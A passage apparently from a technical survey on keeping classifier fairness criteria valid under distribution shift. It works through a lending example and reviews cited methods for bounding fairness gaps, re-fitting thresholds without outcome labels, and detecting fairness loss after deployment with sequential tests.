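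A stricter source correction would not help this lender, because its source gap is already zero. Accuracy trades off against transfer, so the lender could lower the bound only by making worse lending decisions.

### Demographic parity when the features change

For covariate shift, Chen and colleagues measure distance with weights. The weight of a type of applicant is its share of the group in the target divided by its share in the source. A weight of 2 means that such applicants have become twice as common. The bound takes four steps:

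1. Within each group, the weights average 1 over the source.
2. The change in the group's acceptance rate equals the covariance, over the source, between an applicant's weight and the chance that the rule approves them.
3. No covariance is larger than the product of the two standard deviations.
4. If the group's acceptance rate in the source is β, the standard deviation of approval is at most √(β(1 − β)).

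The gap in acceptance rates can therefore grow by at most √(β(1 − β) × V) for each group, where V is the variance of that group's weights.

In the earlier example of an advertising campaign, the shares of applicants with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 went from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The weights are 2, 1/2 and 2/3, with a variance of 0.433. The lender approved everyone with a score of 0.5 or above, so the original acceptance rate β was 0.70, and the bound is √(0.21 × 0.433) = 0.302. The acceptance rate fell by 0.30, to 0.40, so the bound is almost exact.

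The bound can also be useless. Suppose the campaign had instead changed the shares to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The weights would be 1, 1/4 and 2, their variance 0.525, and the bound 0.33. But the acceptance rate would stay at 0.70, because applicants moved only from one approved score to another. The variance measures how much the mix of applicants changed, regardless of which scores were affected.

The proof never uses outcomes, so this bound holds even if the relationship between features and outcomes also changes. But V is hard to choose. A manager may have a view on whether repayment could fall by ten points, but is unlikely to have one on the variance of a set of weights, and small values matter. At an acceptance rate of one half, a variance of 0.01 allows a change of five points, and 0.04 allows ten. The lender can calculate V once the new applications arrive, but by then it can instead count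 how many people from each group the rule approves.

Chen and colleagues also apply the bound to applicants who respond to the rule. In their model, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people within a distance m below the threshold try to rise above it. Those who start closer are more likely to succeed. The variance of the weights is 2m/3. Their formula for this case leaves out the square root that their theorem requires. For m = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, the formula limits the change in a group's acceptance rate to 1.7 points, but the model implies a rise of 5 points. With the square root, the limit is 12.9 points.

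For equality of opportunity, Chen and colleagues first find the lowest and highest TPR that each group could have within its budget, then take the largest gap between one group's highest TPR and the other's lowest. If group A's TPR could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.82 and group B's from 0.70 to 0.84, the worst gap is 0.82 − 0.70 = 0.12. Finding those extremes under covariate shift takes a geometric argument, and they acknowledge that the resulting formula is not easy to interpret.

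### How loose the bounds were on census data

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on the census income data described earlier, with men and women as the groups. They trained a simple linear model for each source and tried a range of thresholds for each sex. They applied models trained on a state's 2014 data to its 2018 data, and models trained on one state's data to another state's data from the same year.

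| Reuse | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2018, same state | demographic parity, prevalence shift | above the real change, but of the same order of magnitude |
| One state to another | demographic parity, covariate shift | useful only for some pairs of thresholds |
| One state to another | equality of opportunity, covariate shift | above the real change, and tighter for more accurate rules |

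A bound of "the same order of magnitude" as the real change can still be several times as large. A lender with a tolerance of five points would reject a rule with a bound of ten, even if the real change turned out to be three. The researchers also made the comparison after the shifts had happened, so it tests the formulas but not whether an analyst in 2014 could have chosen suitable budgets for 2018.

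The data only approximately met the assumption behind each bound. This matters because the bounds for different kinds of shift can't simply be added. If prevalence changes first and then the mix of features changes, the second bound has to start from the unobserved population in between. Combining the bounds would therefore not have covered a move like the one from American to Colombian dermatology patients.

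### Testing a rule before its release

The size of a shift is easier to describe when only the proportions of known groups change. In the earlier rural branch example, a change in the mix of city and country applicants alone lowered group B's TPR from 85% to 82.5%.

Giguere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, designed a family of algorithms called Shifty for this situation. The user states a fairness requirement, an accepted probability δ of returning a model that violates it, and the proportions expected after deployment, either exactly or as a range. The algorithm then works in three steps:

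1. It splits the labelled source data into two parts.
2. It trains a candidate model on the first part, with a penalty for models that look likely to fail the test.
3. On the second part, it weights each case by how much more or less common that person's subgroup will become. From the weighted cases it calculates an upper limit on unfairness in the target, with confidence 1 − δ. If the user gave a range, it uses the proportions that make this limit highest.

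If the limit meets the requirement, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Suppose the lender requires a TPR of at least 0.80 in group B, with δ = 0.05, and has 200 held-out repayers from that group, half from the city and half from the country. Without a shift, the measured TPR is 0.85 and the lower 95% limit is 0.81, so the rule passes. The new branch raises the country's share of group B repayers from a half to three quarters, so the lender gives city cases a weight of 0.5 and country cases a weight of 1.5. The estimate falls only to 0.825, but the lower limit falls to 0.76 because the result now depends mostly on the 100 country repayers. The lender gets no solution, even though a TPR of 0.825 would meet its requirement. It would need about 1,400 held-out repayers for the rule to pass.

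The guarantee comes entirely from the test in the third step, so it does not depend on how the candidate was produced. Giguere and colleagues built fairness into the training, but a lender could instead fit group thresholds on the first part of its data and apply the same test to them on the second.

Their experiments used the Adult census data and records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. In the census data, they compared acceptance rates between Black and white people as the proportions of men and women changed. In the student data, they compared men and women as the racial mix changed. They drew all training and deployment data from fixed populations, so every shift satisfied their assumptions by design.

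With δ set at 0.05, Shifty's rate of unfair models after the shift was always below 5%. Seldonian algorithms, an earlier type that offers the same kind of guarantee only for an unchanged population, were fair before the shift but often unfair after it. Three other fairness methods violated a requirement on the ratio of acceptance rates in every trial, even before the shift, though two of them were not designed for that requirement. RFLearn, a method designed for covariate shift, always failed the demographic parity test, but exceeded the allowed gap by an average of only 0.0175.

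The experiments included 25 trials for each training set size. Even zero failures in 25 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of 11%, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the experiments are. The tested version relies on Student's t-test, which is exact only for normally distributed data and can provide less confidence than promised when samples are small.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. Giguere and colleagues report that Shifty was about as accurate as the Seldonian algorithms and approached the best competitors when it had enough data, although it often returned "no solution found" under some requirements. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments with the original code. They found support for the fairness guarantee but could not confirm that it came without a loss of accuracy.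 The methods they compared used different classifiers and optimizers, so any difference in accuracy was hard to attribute.

### Choosing features that carry over

The shift can be any size if the rule uses only features that the shift does not change. Singh and colleagues choose these features with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They add a variable for the place or period of data collection and draw an arrow from it to everything that may differ between source and target. In their flu simulation, arrows ran from the clinic to age group and to measured temperature, and the method excluded temperature.

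The chosen features must meet two conditions. First, people with the same values of those features must have the same chance of a positive outcome in the source and the target. Second, for equalized odds, the distribution of the features within each combination of group and outcome must stay the same, a condition that Schrouff and colleagues also give. The second condition alone is enough for equalized odds to transfer under any rule based on those features, including group thresholds. If group membership is one of the features, the two conditions together allow only the sizes of the groups to change. The method therefore searches for features that reduce a complicated shift to a demographic shift.

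The algorithm ranks every subset of features by its error in the source and chooses the best subset that the graph allows. It then trains a model on that subset with a fairness constraint. If no subset qualifies, it returns no solution. Trying every subset quickly becomes impractical because 20 features have about a million subsets. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest discarding weak predictors first.

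They tested the method on about 24,000 intensive care patients, predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They created the shift by removing half of the women from the source and deleting the result of one blood test for half of the cases in the target. Based on the graph, they left that test out of the model. Models without it predicted better in the target than models with every feature. Adding the fairness constraint cut the violation of equalized odds between men and women by 47%, while a measure of predictive performance fell by only 0.8%. But they filled in the missing results with the average, so part of the advantage may come from the models with every feature handling those filled-in values poorly.

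Singh and colleagues prove that, among fair models, the method has the lowest possible worst-case error over all targets that meet the conditions. The proof covers demographic parity and equal TPR or equal FPR, each taken alone. The method loses accuracy when the shift is mild. When the simulated clinics differed only slightly, for example, leaving out temperature discarded useful information. Giguere and colleagues object that the causal graph is often unknown and that the method gives no stated level of confidence. Singh and colleagues recommend a cautious graph that leaves out an arrow only when there is good reason to, so that in doubtful cases the method finds no solution instead of returning an unfair model.

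### When a fairness constraint helps in the target

A correction that still works after the shift may reduce accuracy, and whether it does can depend on the shift. Maity and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, study source data that contain too few people from some groups. They assume that each group's error under a given model is the same in source and target, so only the groups' shares change.

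Suppose an unconstrained model misclassifies 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, while a model constrained to equal error rates misclassifies 18% of each group.

| Minority's share | Unconstrained error | Constrained error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (source) | 12% | 18% |
| 40% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 18% |

The constraint reduces accuracy unless the minority makes up more than 40% of the target. The same calculation applies to group thresholds, as long as each group's errors stay the same.

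Maity and colleagues prove that a model constrained to satisfy equalized odds can recover the best rule for the target from a biased sample. This holds if the best rule is itself fair and the sampling bias changed only the mix of groups among positives and among negatives, not the overall share of positives. They also construct a case in which the best rule is fair but the constraint still increases error in the target, so the first condition is not enough by itself.

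The theory was tested on models trained on COMPAS and Adult, with and without an equalized-odds constraint. The target was a subsample with equal numbers of people from each of the four combinations of sex and race.

| Accuracy | Constrained, balanced target | Unconstrained, balanced target | Constrained, source | Unconstrained, source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.2% | 63.4% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
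| Adult | 85.2% | 84.8% | 84.3% | 84.7% |

As predicted, the constraint helped in the balanced target and hurt in the source, though the differences were small. These tests don't show whether real deployment populations are more balanced than the data organisations train on. Maity and colleagues expect society to become more balanced, but an organisation can check this among its own applicants.

### Where the budget comes from

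All these methods depend on an assumption about the target population that labelled source data cannot confirm. Chen and colleagues must specify the size of the shift and usually its kind, Shifty requires a range of proportions, and Singh and colleagues need a causal graph. Singh and colleagues note that without outcomes from the target, an analyst can test only the condition for demographic parity, which involves just features and group.

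Mistaking the kind of shift can cause a larger error than mistaking its size. In the advertising example, the group's prevalence fell from 0.50 to 0.38. A lender that predicted this fall exactly, but assumed a prevalence shift, would have calculated that the acceptance rate could change by at most 0.12 × (0.88 − 0.52) ≈ 0.04. It actually changed by 0.30, about seven times as much.

A lender can use past records to choose the size of shift to plan for. Suppose it has records of ten yearly changes in repayment and sets its limit at the largest. If next year's change is drawn independently from the same distribution as those ten, the probability that it exceeds the limit is at most one in eleven. But this assumes that years, rather than applicants, are i.i.d., and a recession or a new relief programme would break that assumption.

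Chen and colleagues reply that a fairness guarantee needs a stated limit on shift for the same reason that a measurement needs a margin of error. An analyst can also use the bound in reverse, starting from a tolerated gap and solving for the shift budget. If the lender tolerates a gap of five points in acceptance rates and sets the same budget for both groups, that budget can be at most 0.05/(0.60 + 0.50), or about 4.5 points of prevalence. The lender can then check whether repayment rates in its two groups have ever moved that far in opposite directions. If they have, the lender knows before approving anyone that it should not promise demographic parity with these thresholds.

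A refusal on these grounds is better supported than an approval. Under a prevalence shift, some target within the budget does produce the worst gap, so a lender that considers such a target realistic has good reason to refuse. The covariate-shift bound is looser, so the lender may refuse a rule that would have stayed fair. An approval is only as reliable as the budget, but a written budget gives the lender a figure to compare with next year's repayments.

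## Can a correction be re-fitted without outcome labels?

A lender can restore demographic parity without waiting for repayments, because it needs only current scores and group labels. In an earlier example, one group's scores rose by 0.2 standard deviations, which raised its acceptance rate from 40% to 48%. The lender can return the rate to 40% by moving that group's threshold to the 60th percentile of its current scores, whatever kind of shift caused the change.

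The remaining problem is sampling error. With 500 recent applicants in each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap in acceptance rates is about six percentage points, and with 2,000 it is about three.

The lender must also decide how many people to approve. If a recession has made repayment rarer, approving 40% of each group still satisfies demographic parity, but more of the borrowers default. To choose a better rate, the lender has to estimate how many applicants would repay.

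Asiaee and Aryan designed an algorithm for this, called TAP-GPPS (target-aware post-processing under group-conditional prior probability shift). It assumes a group-conditional prevalence shift and has three steps:

1. Estimate each group's new prevalence from the scores of current applicants.
2. Correct each score for the new prevalence by Bayes' rule.
3. For each of a range of acceptance rates, find the group thresholds that produce it, then choose the rate with the lowest estimated error.

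### Estimating the new prevalence

In the earlier example, a group's applicants score 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and each score equals the chance of repaying in the source population. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.5 or above. In the source, the shares of applicants with the three scores were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, prevalence was 0.50, the TPR was 0.88 and the FPR was 0.52. This month the shares are 0.39, 0.40 and 0.21, so the acceptance rate has fallen from 0.70 to 0.61.

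One way to estimate the new prevalence uses the confusion matrix, the table of decisions against outcomes in the source. Under a prevalence shift, TPR and FPR keep their source values, so the lender can solve the formula for the acceptance rate to find π:

new prevalence = (new acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.61 − 0.52) / (0.88 − 0.52) = 0.25. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that the estimate converges to the true value as both samples grow, and extend the method to more than two outcomes. Their motivating example is a hospital whose model suddenly flags 5% of patients for pneumonia instead of 0.1%. The method works even with badly calibrated scores, as long as TPR and FPR differ.

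The prevalence estimate is unreliable if TPR and FPR differ only slightly, because it is calculated by dividing by their difference. A difference of 0.36 nearly triples any error in the acceptance rate. With 500 current applicants, the margin of error on the estimated prevalence is then 12 percentage points, even if the lender knows TPR and FPR exactly.

The other main method is expectation maximization (EM), which uses the scores themselves. It starts with a guess at the new prevalence, usually the old one, and corrects every score to fit that guess. The average of the corrected scores is the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess stops changing. In the example, the first three guesses are 0.50, 0.446 and 0.404, and they eventually settle at 0.25. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) treats EM as a form of maximum likelihood, which means EM searches for the prevalence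 that makes the current scores most probable.

These two approaches are still the state of the art for adjusting an existing model, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). EM performs best in experiments when the analyst first recalibrates the scores. It also needs a reasonably accurate model, a condition that later papers rarely mention.

### Correcting the scores

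Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of repayment by the same factor for everyone in the group:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the old prevalence and π′ is the new one. If prevalence falls from 0.50 to 0.25, the factor is 1/3, and scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.08, 0.25 and 0.57.

The correction does not change the order of people within a group. At any given acceptance rate, the lender therefore approves the same people with or without it. Its value lies in showing which acceptance rate to choose, because the lender can now estimate the share of wrong decisions in each group:

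error = π′ × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π′) × FPR

If the lender keeps approving everyone who originally scored 0.5 or above, it will be wrong about 42% of the group (0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.52). If it approves only those who originally scored 0.8, TPR is 0.48, FPR is 0.12, and the error rate falls to 22%.

### What TAP-GPPS achieved

Asiaee and Aryan tested the algorithm on two simulated groups whose prevalences were 0.3 and 0.5 in the source and 0.5 and 0.3 in the target. They chose thresholds on one set of target cases and measured the results on another. The table gives averages over ten runs. The equalized-odds gap is again the TPR gap plus the FPR gap.

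| Method | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates | Equalized-odds gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| Thresholds reset, scores uncorrected | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| TAP-GPPS with EM | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |
| TAP-GPPS with the confusion matrix | 0.811 | 0.020 | 0.154 | 0.228 |
| Thresholds tuned on target outcomes | 0.818 | 0.037 | 0.104 | 0.196 |

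Resetting the thresholds on uncorrected scores achieved nearly all of the improvement in demographic parity. The full method's further improvement, from 0.023 to 0.020, is too small to count as evidence for it, since the standard deviations between runs were 0.016 and 0.013. There is little reason to expect a larger improvement, because the correction leaves each group's ranking unchanged. A lender that only wants equal acceptance rates can skip the prevalence estimates and Bayes' rule, and so need not assume a prevalence shift.

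The correction should help more with choosing the acceptance rate, but accuracy hardly changed for that choice either. Thresholds tuned on real target outcomes were slightly more accurate but had a larger parity gap.

Restoring demographic parity raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15, because the two criteria conflict when prevalences differ. A lender that uses equalized odds as its criterion should therefore not re-fit for demographic parity after such a shift.

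Asiaee and Aryan also applied TAP-GPPS to the resampled Adult census data described earlier, with men and women as the groups.

| Target shares of high earners in the two groups | Parity gap, old thresholds | Parity gap, TAP-GPPS | Accuracy, TAP-GPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 and 0.45 | 0.216 | 0.006 | 0.806 |
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.821 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.850 |

Enforcing parity lowered accuracy by 2.5 points in the second row, from 0.846 with the old thresholds, and by only half a point in the third, from 0.855. Demographic parity lowers accuracy substantially when the groups' prevalences are far apart. With prevalences of 0.08 and 0.45 in two groups of equal size, equal acceptance rates would lead to wrong decisions for about 18.5% of people, even with an otherwise perfect model.

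EM and the confusion matrix gave almost identical results when each group had at least 500 unlabelled target cases. Asiaee and Aryan recommend EM for well-calibrated models and the confusion matrix for others. They created the Adult shifts by resampling, which guaranteed that the assumption behind both estimators held.

### Equalized odds under covariate shift

Thresholds for equalized odds do need re-fitting under covariate shift. If the scores are still calibrated, the lender can estimate both rates without waiting for outcomes. An applicant with a score of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a repayer and 0.2 of a defaulter, so

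TPR = sum of approved applicants' scores / sum of all applicants' scores

Among 1,000 current applicants in the example, 390 score 0.2, 400 score 0.5 and 210 score 0.8. These groups include 78, 200 and 168 expected repayers, or 446 in all. The lender approves the 368 expected repayers who score 0.5 or 0.8, for a TPR of 0.83. To bring the rate back to 0.88, it can also approve a random 31% of the applicants who score 0.2.

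Scores can lose their calibration when the mix of people behind each score changes, as *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) shows formally. Suppose half of the applicants with a score of 0.5 have files that imply a 40% chance of repaying, and the other half 60%. If the first group grows to 80% of the applicants with that score, the repayment rate at that score falls from 50% to 44%. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) therefore warns against simplifying the features before estimating prevalence.

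Importance weighting avoids this by using the full features. The lender weights its labelled source cases to match the target's mix of features, much as Kallus and Zhou weighted approved applicants to represent everyone who applied. In the example, the weights for the three scores are 0.39/0.30 = 1.3, 1 and 0.7. The source's 60, 200 and 240 repayers then count as 78, 200 and 168, which again gives a TPR of 0.83. The lender can then re-fit its thresholds on the weighted data.

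With many features, the lender cannot simply count each type of applicant. Singh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell target cases from source cases. If the training data has equal numbers of both and the classifier estimates a probability p that an applicant comes from the target, that applicant's weight is p/(1 − p).

Large weights make the estimate less precise. If a type of applicant grows from 1% of the source to 20% of the target, each such case counts 20 times, and 1,000 labelled cases carry about as much information as 215 unweighted ones. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) argues that even modest shifts often break the conditions for reliable weighting, and proposes a training method designed to be less fragile. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) proposes learning the weights while training the model, using only a few unlabelled target cases. Both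 are in-processing methods, so an organisation that cannot retrain its model cannot use them.

Retraining can also help when the target contains new kinds of cases, which no weighting of the source data can represent. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, train a model on both labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The model labels the unlabelled images itself, and training penalizes it if its answer changes when an image is cropped or otherwise altered. The penalty gives more weight to groups with few confident answers, so that the model becomes about equally consistent for each group.

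They tested this on two collections of face photographs, with gender as the outcome and race as the protected attribute. They defined the equalized-odds gap as the average of the differences between groups in true positive and true negative rates.

| Training method | Accuracy, source | Gap, source | Accuracy, target | Gap, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair training on the source alone | 93.2% | 2.4 points | 74.4% | 9.8 points |
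| With ordinary consistency training | 96.6% | 2.2 points | 83.9% | 9.3 points |
| With fair consistency training | 96.1% | 2.6 points | 85.5% | 5.7 points |

The method helped, but the target gap was still more than twice the source gap. The method also depends on suitable alterations. When An and colleagues used only cropping and flipping, target accuracy fell to 77.3%, although the gap was no larger. Cropping a photo doesn't change whose face it shows, but it is less clear which changes to a credit file should leave the prediction unchanged. For census records, An and colleagues made small random changes to the data, and a model trained this way in California was fairer in most other states than one trained for fairness on California's data alone.

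### Two explanations for the same scores

The lender's current scores are compatible with both a prevalence shift and a covariate shift, which imply very different things about its applicants.

| | Source | If prevalence shifted | If the mix of features shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares scoring 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.39, 0.40, 0.21 | 0.39, 0.40, 0.21 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
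| Prevalence | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| TPR | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| FPR | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| PPV | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Under a prevalence shift, the scores are out of date, and people who score 0.5 now repay only a quarter of the time. Under a covariate shift, half of them still repay, and the only change is that more people have low scores. Data on more unlabelled applicants would make the estimates of the three shares more precise, but it wouldn't distinguish the two shifts, because the shares are the same in both.

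A lender that assumes the wrong kind of shift can make its decisions less fair. Suppose the lender's other group has not changed and still has a TPR of 0.88. If prevalence shifted, equality of opportunity still holds and the lender should keep its thresholds. If it instead assumes a covariate shift and approves 31% of the people who score 0.2, it raises the shifted group's TPR to 0.92 and its FPR to 0.67, creating gaps between the groups. The opposite mistake can be worse. A lender that wrongly assumes a prevalence shift may refuse everyone who scores 0.5, because it expects only a quarter of them to repay. The shifted group's actual TPR would then fall to 0.38.

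Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this result. An analyst who knows the full source distribution and the target's feature distribution still cannot determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the target without an assumption that fixes how features relate to outcomes. In their example, covariate shift and prevalence shift produce the same target feature distribution but different errors for every classifier. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the distribution of scores among positives, which determines TPR. Singh and colleagues add that equalized odds can remain unknown even when the analyst can determine the model's overall accuracy, for example if a feature's measurement error differs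 between groups.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out a prevalence shift. In the source, 40% of repayers and 40% of defaulters scored 0.5, so if only prevalence had changed, 40% of all applicants would still score 0.5. The earlier advertising campaign cut that share to 20%. The confusion-matrix formula would then have given a prevalence of (0.40 − 0.52)/0.36 = −0.33, which is impossible. But a plausible estimate does not confirm a prevalence shift, and covariate shift is consistent with any new mix of the kinds of applicants already present in the source. A concept shift can leave the scores unchanged, in which case no method here would detect it.

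González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) showed in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* how much the choice matters on real text. They used models trained on 5,000 product reviews to estimate the share of positive opinions in samples of 500. The third method in the table averages the scores, which is correct under covariate shift if the scores stay calibrated.

| Average error of the estimated share, in points | Confusion matrix | EM | Average score |
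|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive reviews changed by 50 points | 8.6 to 8.9 | 2.4 to 2.9 | 16.0 to 16.2 |
| Share unchanged, from books to electronics | 9.0 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Share unchanged, from electronics to books | 14.7 | 20.0 | 6.5 |

EM was best when prevalence changed and worst when only the type of product did. It often did best when both changed, but González and colleagues found no method that worked for every kind of shift they simulated. Switching to a related task doesn't avoid the difficulty, because Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a perfect method for calibrating scores, estimating prevalence or predicting accuracy in the target would also solve the other two.

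Narrower assumptions can allow for more than one kind of change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that, under a further technical condition, the target distribution can be identified when only a few features shift along with the outcome. At the lender, applicants' ages and repayment rates might both change, but the lender would need a reason to believe that the distribution of the other features stays the same among applicants of a given age and outcome.

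A few outcomes help much more. Of 50 approved applicants in the example, about 18 would repay after the prevalence shift and about 30 after the covariate shift, so their repayments would usually show which shift had happened. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) combines a small labelled sample with calibrated scores for many unlabelled cases, and estimates group gaps more accurately than the labelled sample could alone. However, the lender sees repayments only from applicants it approves, and these cannot show whether the people it refuses have changed.

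### When group labels are missing or guessed

To re-fit, the lender also needs to know each applicant's group, both to estimate each group's rates and to apply the right threshold. Asiaee and Aryan list this requirement as a limitation of TAP-GPPS. A lender without group records might guess membership from names and addresses, but thresholds fitted to those guesses equalize rates between the guessed groups, not necessarily the real ones.

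Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and group A's mean is 1 point higher than group B's. The lender's guesses of group membership are wrong for a random 10% of each group. The lender sets its thresholds to approve 40% of each guessed group, so it measures a gap of zero, but it actually approves 46% of group A and 34% of group B. That 12-point gap is still much smaller than the 37-point gap a single threshold would leave.

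Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, found a similar benefit for the method of Hardt and colleagues. They showed that the correction is guaranteed to reduce bias when the errors in group labels meet certain conditions. In their experiments under those conditions, the wrong labels usually did not make the corrected classifier less accurate. Because the guarantee depends on the kind of error, a lender should check whether its guesses about group membership are wrong more often for people with certain scores or outcomes.

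Guessing group membership from proxies can also leave the size of a gap unknown. For example, a district's creditworthy applicants might be split evenly between groups A and B, and a lender might approve half of them. If the lender knows only their addresses, the approved applicants could all be from group A, all from group B, or any mixture. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that the gap in true positive rates (TPR) generally can't be identified from such proxies, even with unlimited data.

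A lender that only wants to measure a gap doesn't have to guess each person's group. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) applies prevalence estimation to group membership. The lender estimates group B's share of its approved applicants and of its refused applicants, then uses the number of people approved and refused to calculate each group's acceptance rate. If it approves 500 people and refuses 500, and group B makes up 30% of those approved and 50% of those refused, the acceptance rates are 150/400 = 38% for group B and 350/600 = 58% for group A.

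*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses a small sample of people whose groups are known to calculate limits on the gaps between groups in acceptance rates, TPR and FPR. Its measurement experiments used estimated race probabilities for 150,000 people and the true race of only 1,500 of them. The limits on the TPR and FPR gaps also require outcomes, so a lender in a changed population would still have to wait to see who repays before calculating them.

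## How can a loss of fairness be detected after deployment?

How soon a lender can detect a loss of fairness depends on the fairness criterion it has chosen. It can count its approvals on the day it makes them, but it learns about its errors only as loans fall due.

| Figure, by group | What the lender needs | Available | Criterion it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | decisions | same day | demographic parity |
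| Distribution of scores | scores | same day | none by itself |
| Group size | group labels | same day | none by itself |
| PPV | repayments on approved loans | after the loan term | predictive parity |
| TPR | repayments, and outcomes for some refused applicants | after the loan term | equality of opportunity |
| FPR | the same as for TPR | after the loan term | equalized odds, together with TPR |

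Scores and group sizes are still worth monitoring. A change in a group's scores may mean its threshold is out of date, and the group's size limits how precisely the lender can measure everything else.

The lender could count payments missed in the first six months instead of waiting a full loan term, but early missed payments are a different outcome from default and may predict it better in one group than in the other. A hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days waits only a month and also learns what happened to patients it did not flag, but its records can still be incomplete. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and could not count patients who returned to a different hospital. If patients in one group go to a different hospital more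 often, the model's PPV for that group will look too low.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose both groups had a TPR of 0.80 and group B's has fallen to 0.75. The lender wants an 80% chance of noticing (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of repayers it needs from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

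The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Only people with a positive outcome count towards the sample size, so the number of people the organisation must follow depends on prevalence.

| Prevalence | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,180 |
| 30% | 3,630 |
| 8% | 13,600 |
| 1% | 109,000 |

Detecting a fall to 0.70 would take only about 290 repayers per group. Demographic parity is measured over all applicants, not just those who repay, and detecting a fall in one group's acceptance rate from 0.50 to 0.45 takes about 1,560 applicants per group.

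When outcomes are rare, collecting enough of them to detect a gap can take longer than the useful life of a model. In the study of surgery at American veterans' hospitals, fewer than 37 women died per quarter. Detecting a five-point gap in TPR between men and women would have required about 590 deaths among women, or about four years of data, even if the men's TPR had been known exactly.

Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that small hospitals could pool their data through regional record exchanges. Pooling solves the problem of small samples, but it can hide a fairness gap that has opened at only one hospital.

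### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The calculation above is for a single test at a planned time, but a lender that monitors its decisions will test repeatedly. If the real gap is zero and the lender tests each month's new cases at the 5% significance level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). If it re-tests all its accumulated data instead, the chance grows more slowly, to about 19% after ten equally spaced tests, but it approaches 100% if the tests continue indefinitely.

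The lender could make each test stricter than the last, for example by halving the significance level each time so that the levels never add up to more than 5%. By the twelfth test, the level would be about 1 in 80,000. A gap that opened in the second year would have to be very large to trigger an alarm.

### A test that allows continual checks

Sequential tests stay valid however often the analyst checks the data. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents one for fairness, based on an imaginary bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system is unfair.

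At the lender, each round takes one repayer from each group. Let D be 1 if the lender approved only the one from group A, −1 if it approved only the one from group B, and 0 if it treated both alike. The bettor chooses a stake λ before seeing the decisions, and the round multiplies the wealth by

1 + λD

With λ = 0.2, the wealth grows by 20% when the lender approved only the repayer from group A and shrinks by 20% in the opposite case. If the TPRs are equal, the two cases are equally likely, so no stake has an expected gain. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The auditor declares the system unfair when the wealth reaches 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the system.

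If the TPRs are 0.80 and 0.75, the lender approves only the repayer from group A in 20% of pairs and only the one from group B in 15%. The best stake is then 1/7, and the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 850 pairs on average. With TPRs of 0.80 and 0.60, it takes about 70. A real auditor doesn't know the rates, so the algorithm starts with a stake of zero and learns the size and direction from earlier rounds, which takes longer. Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of pairs is at most of the order of

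(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

where Δ is the gap. In the worst case, no test of this kind can beat that by more than a logarithmic factor.

The test requires cases within each group to be selected at random or with known probabilities, but the data need not be i.i.d. Both TPRs may change from month to month, and a false alarm remains unlikely as long as they stay equal. If a gap opens and stays above a minimum size, the test will eventually detect it, but detection is not guaranteed if the gap closes again.

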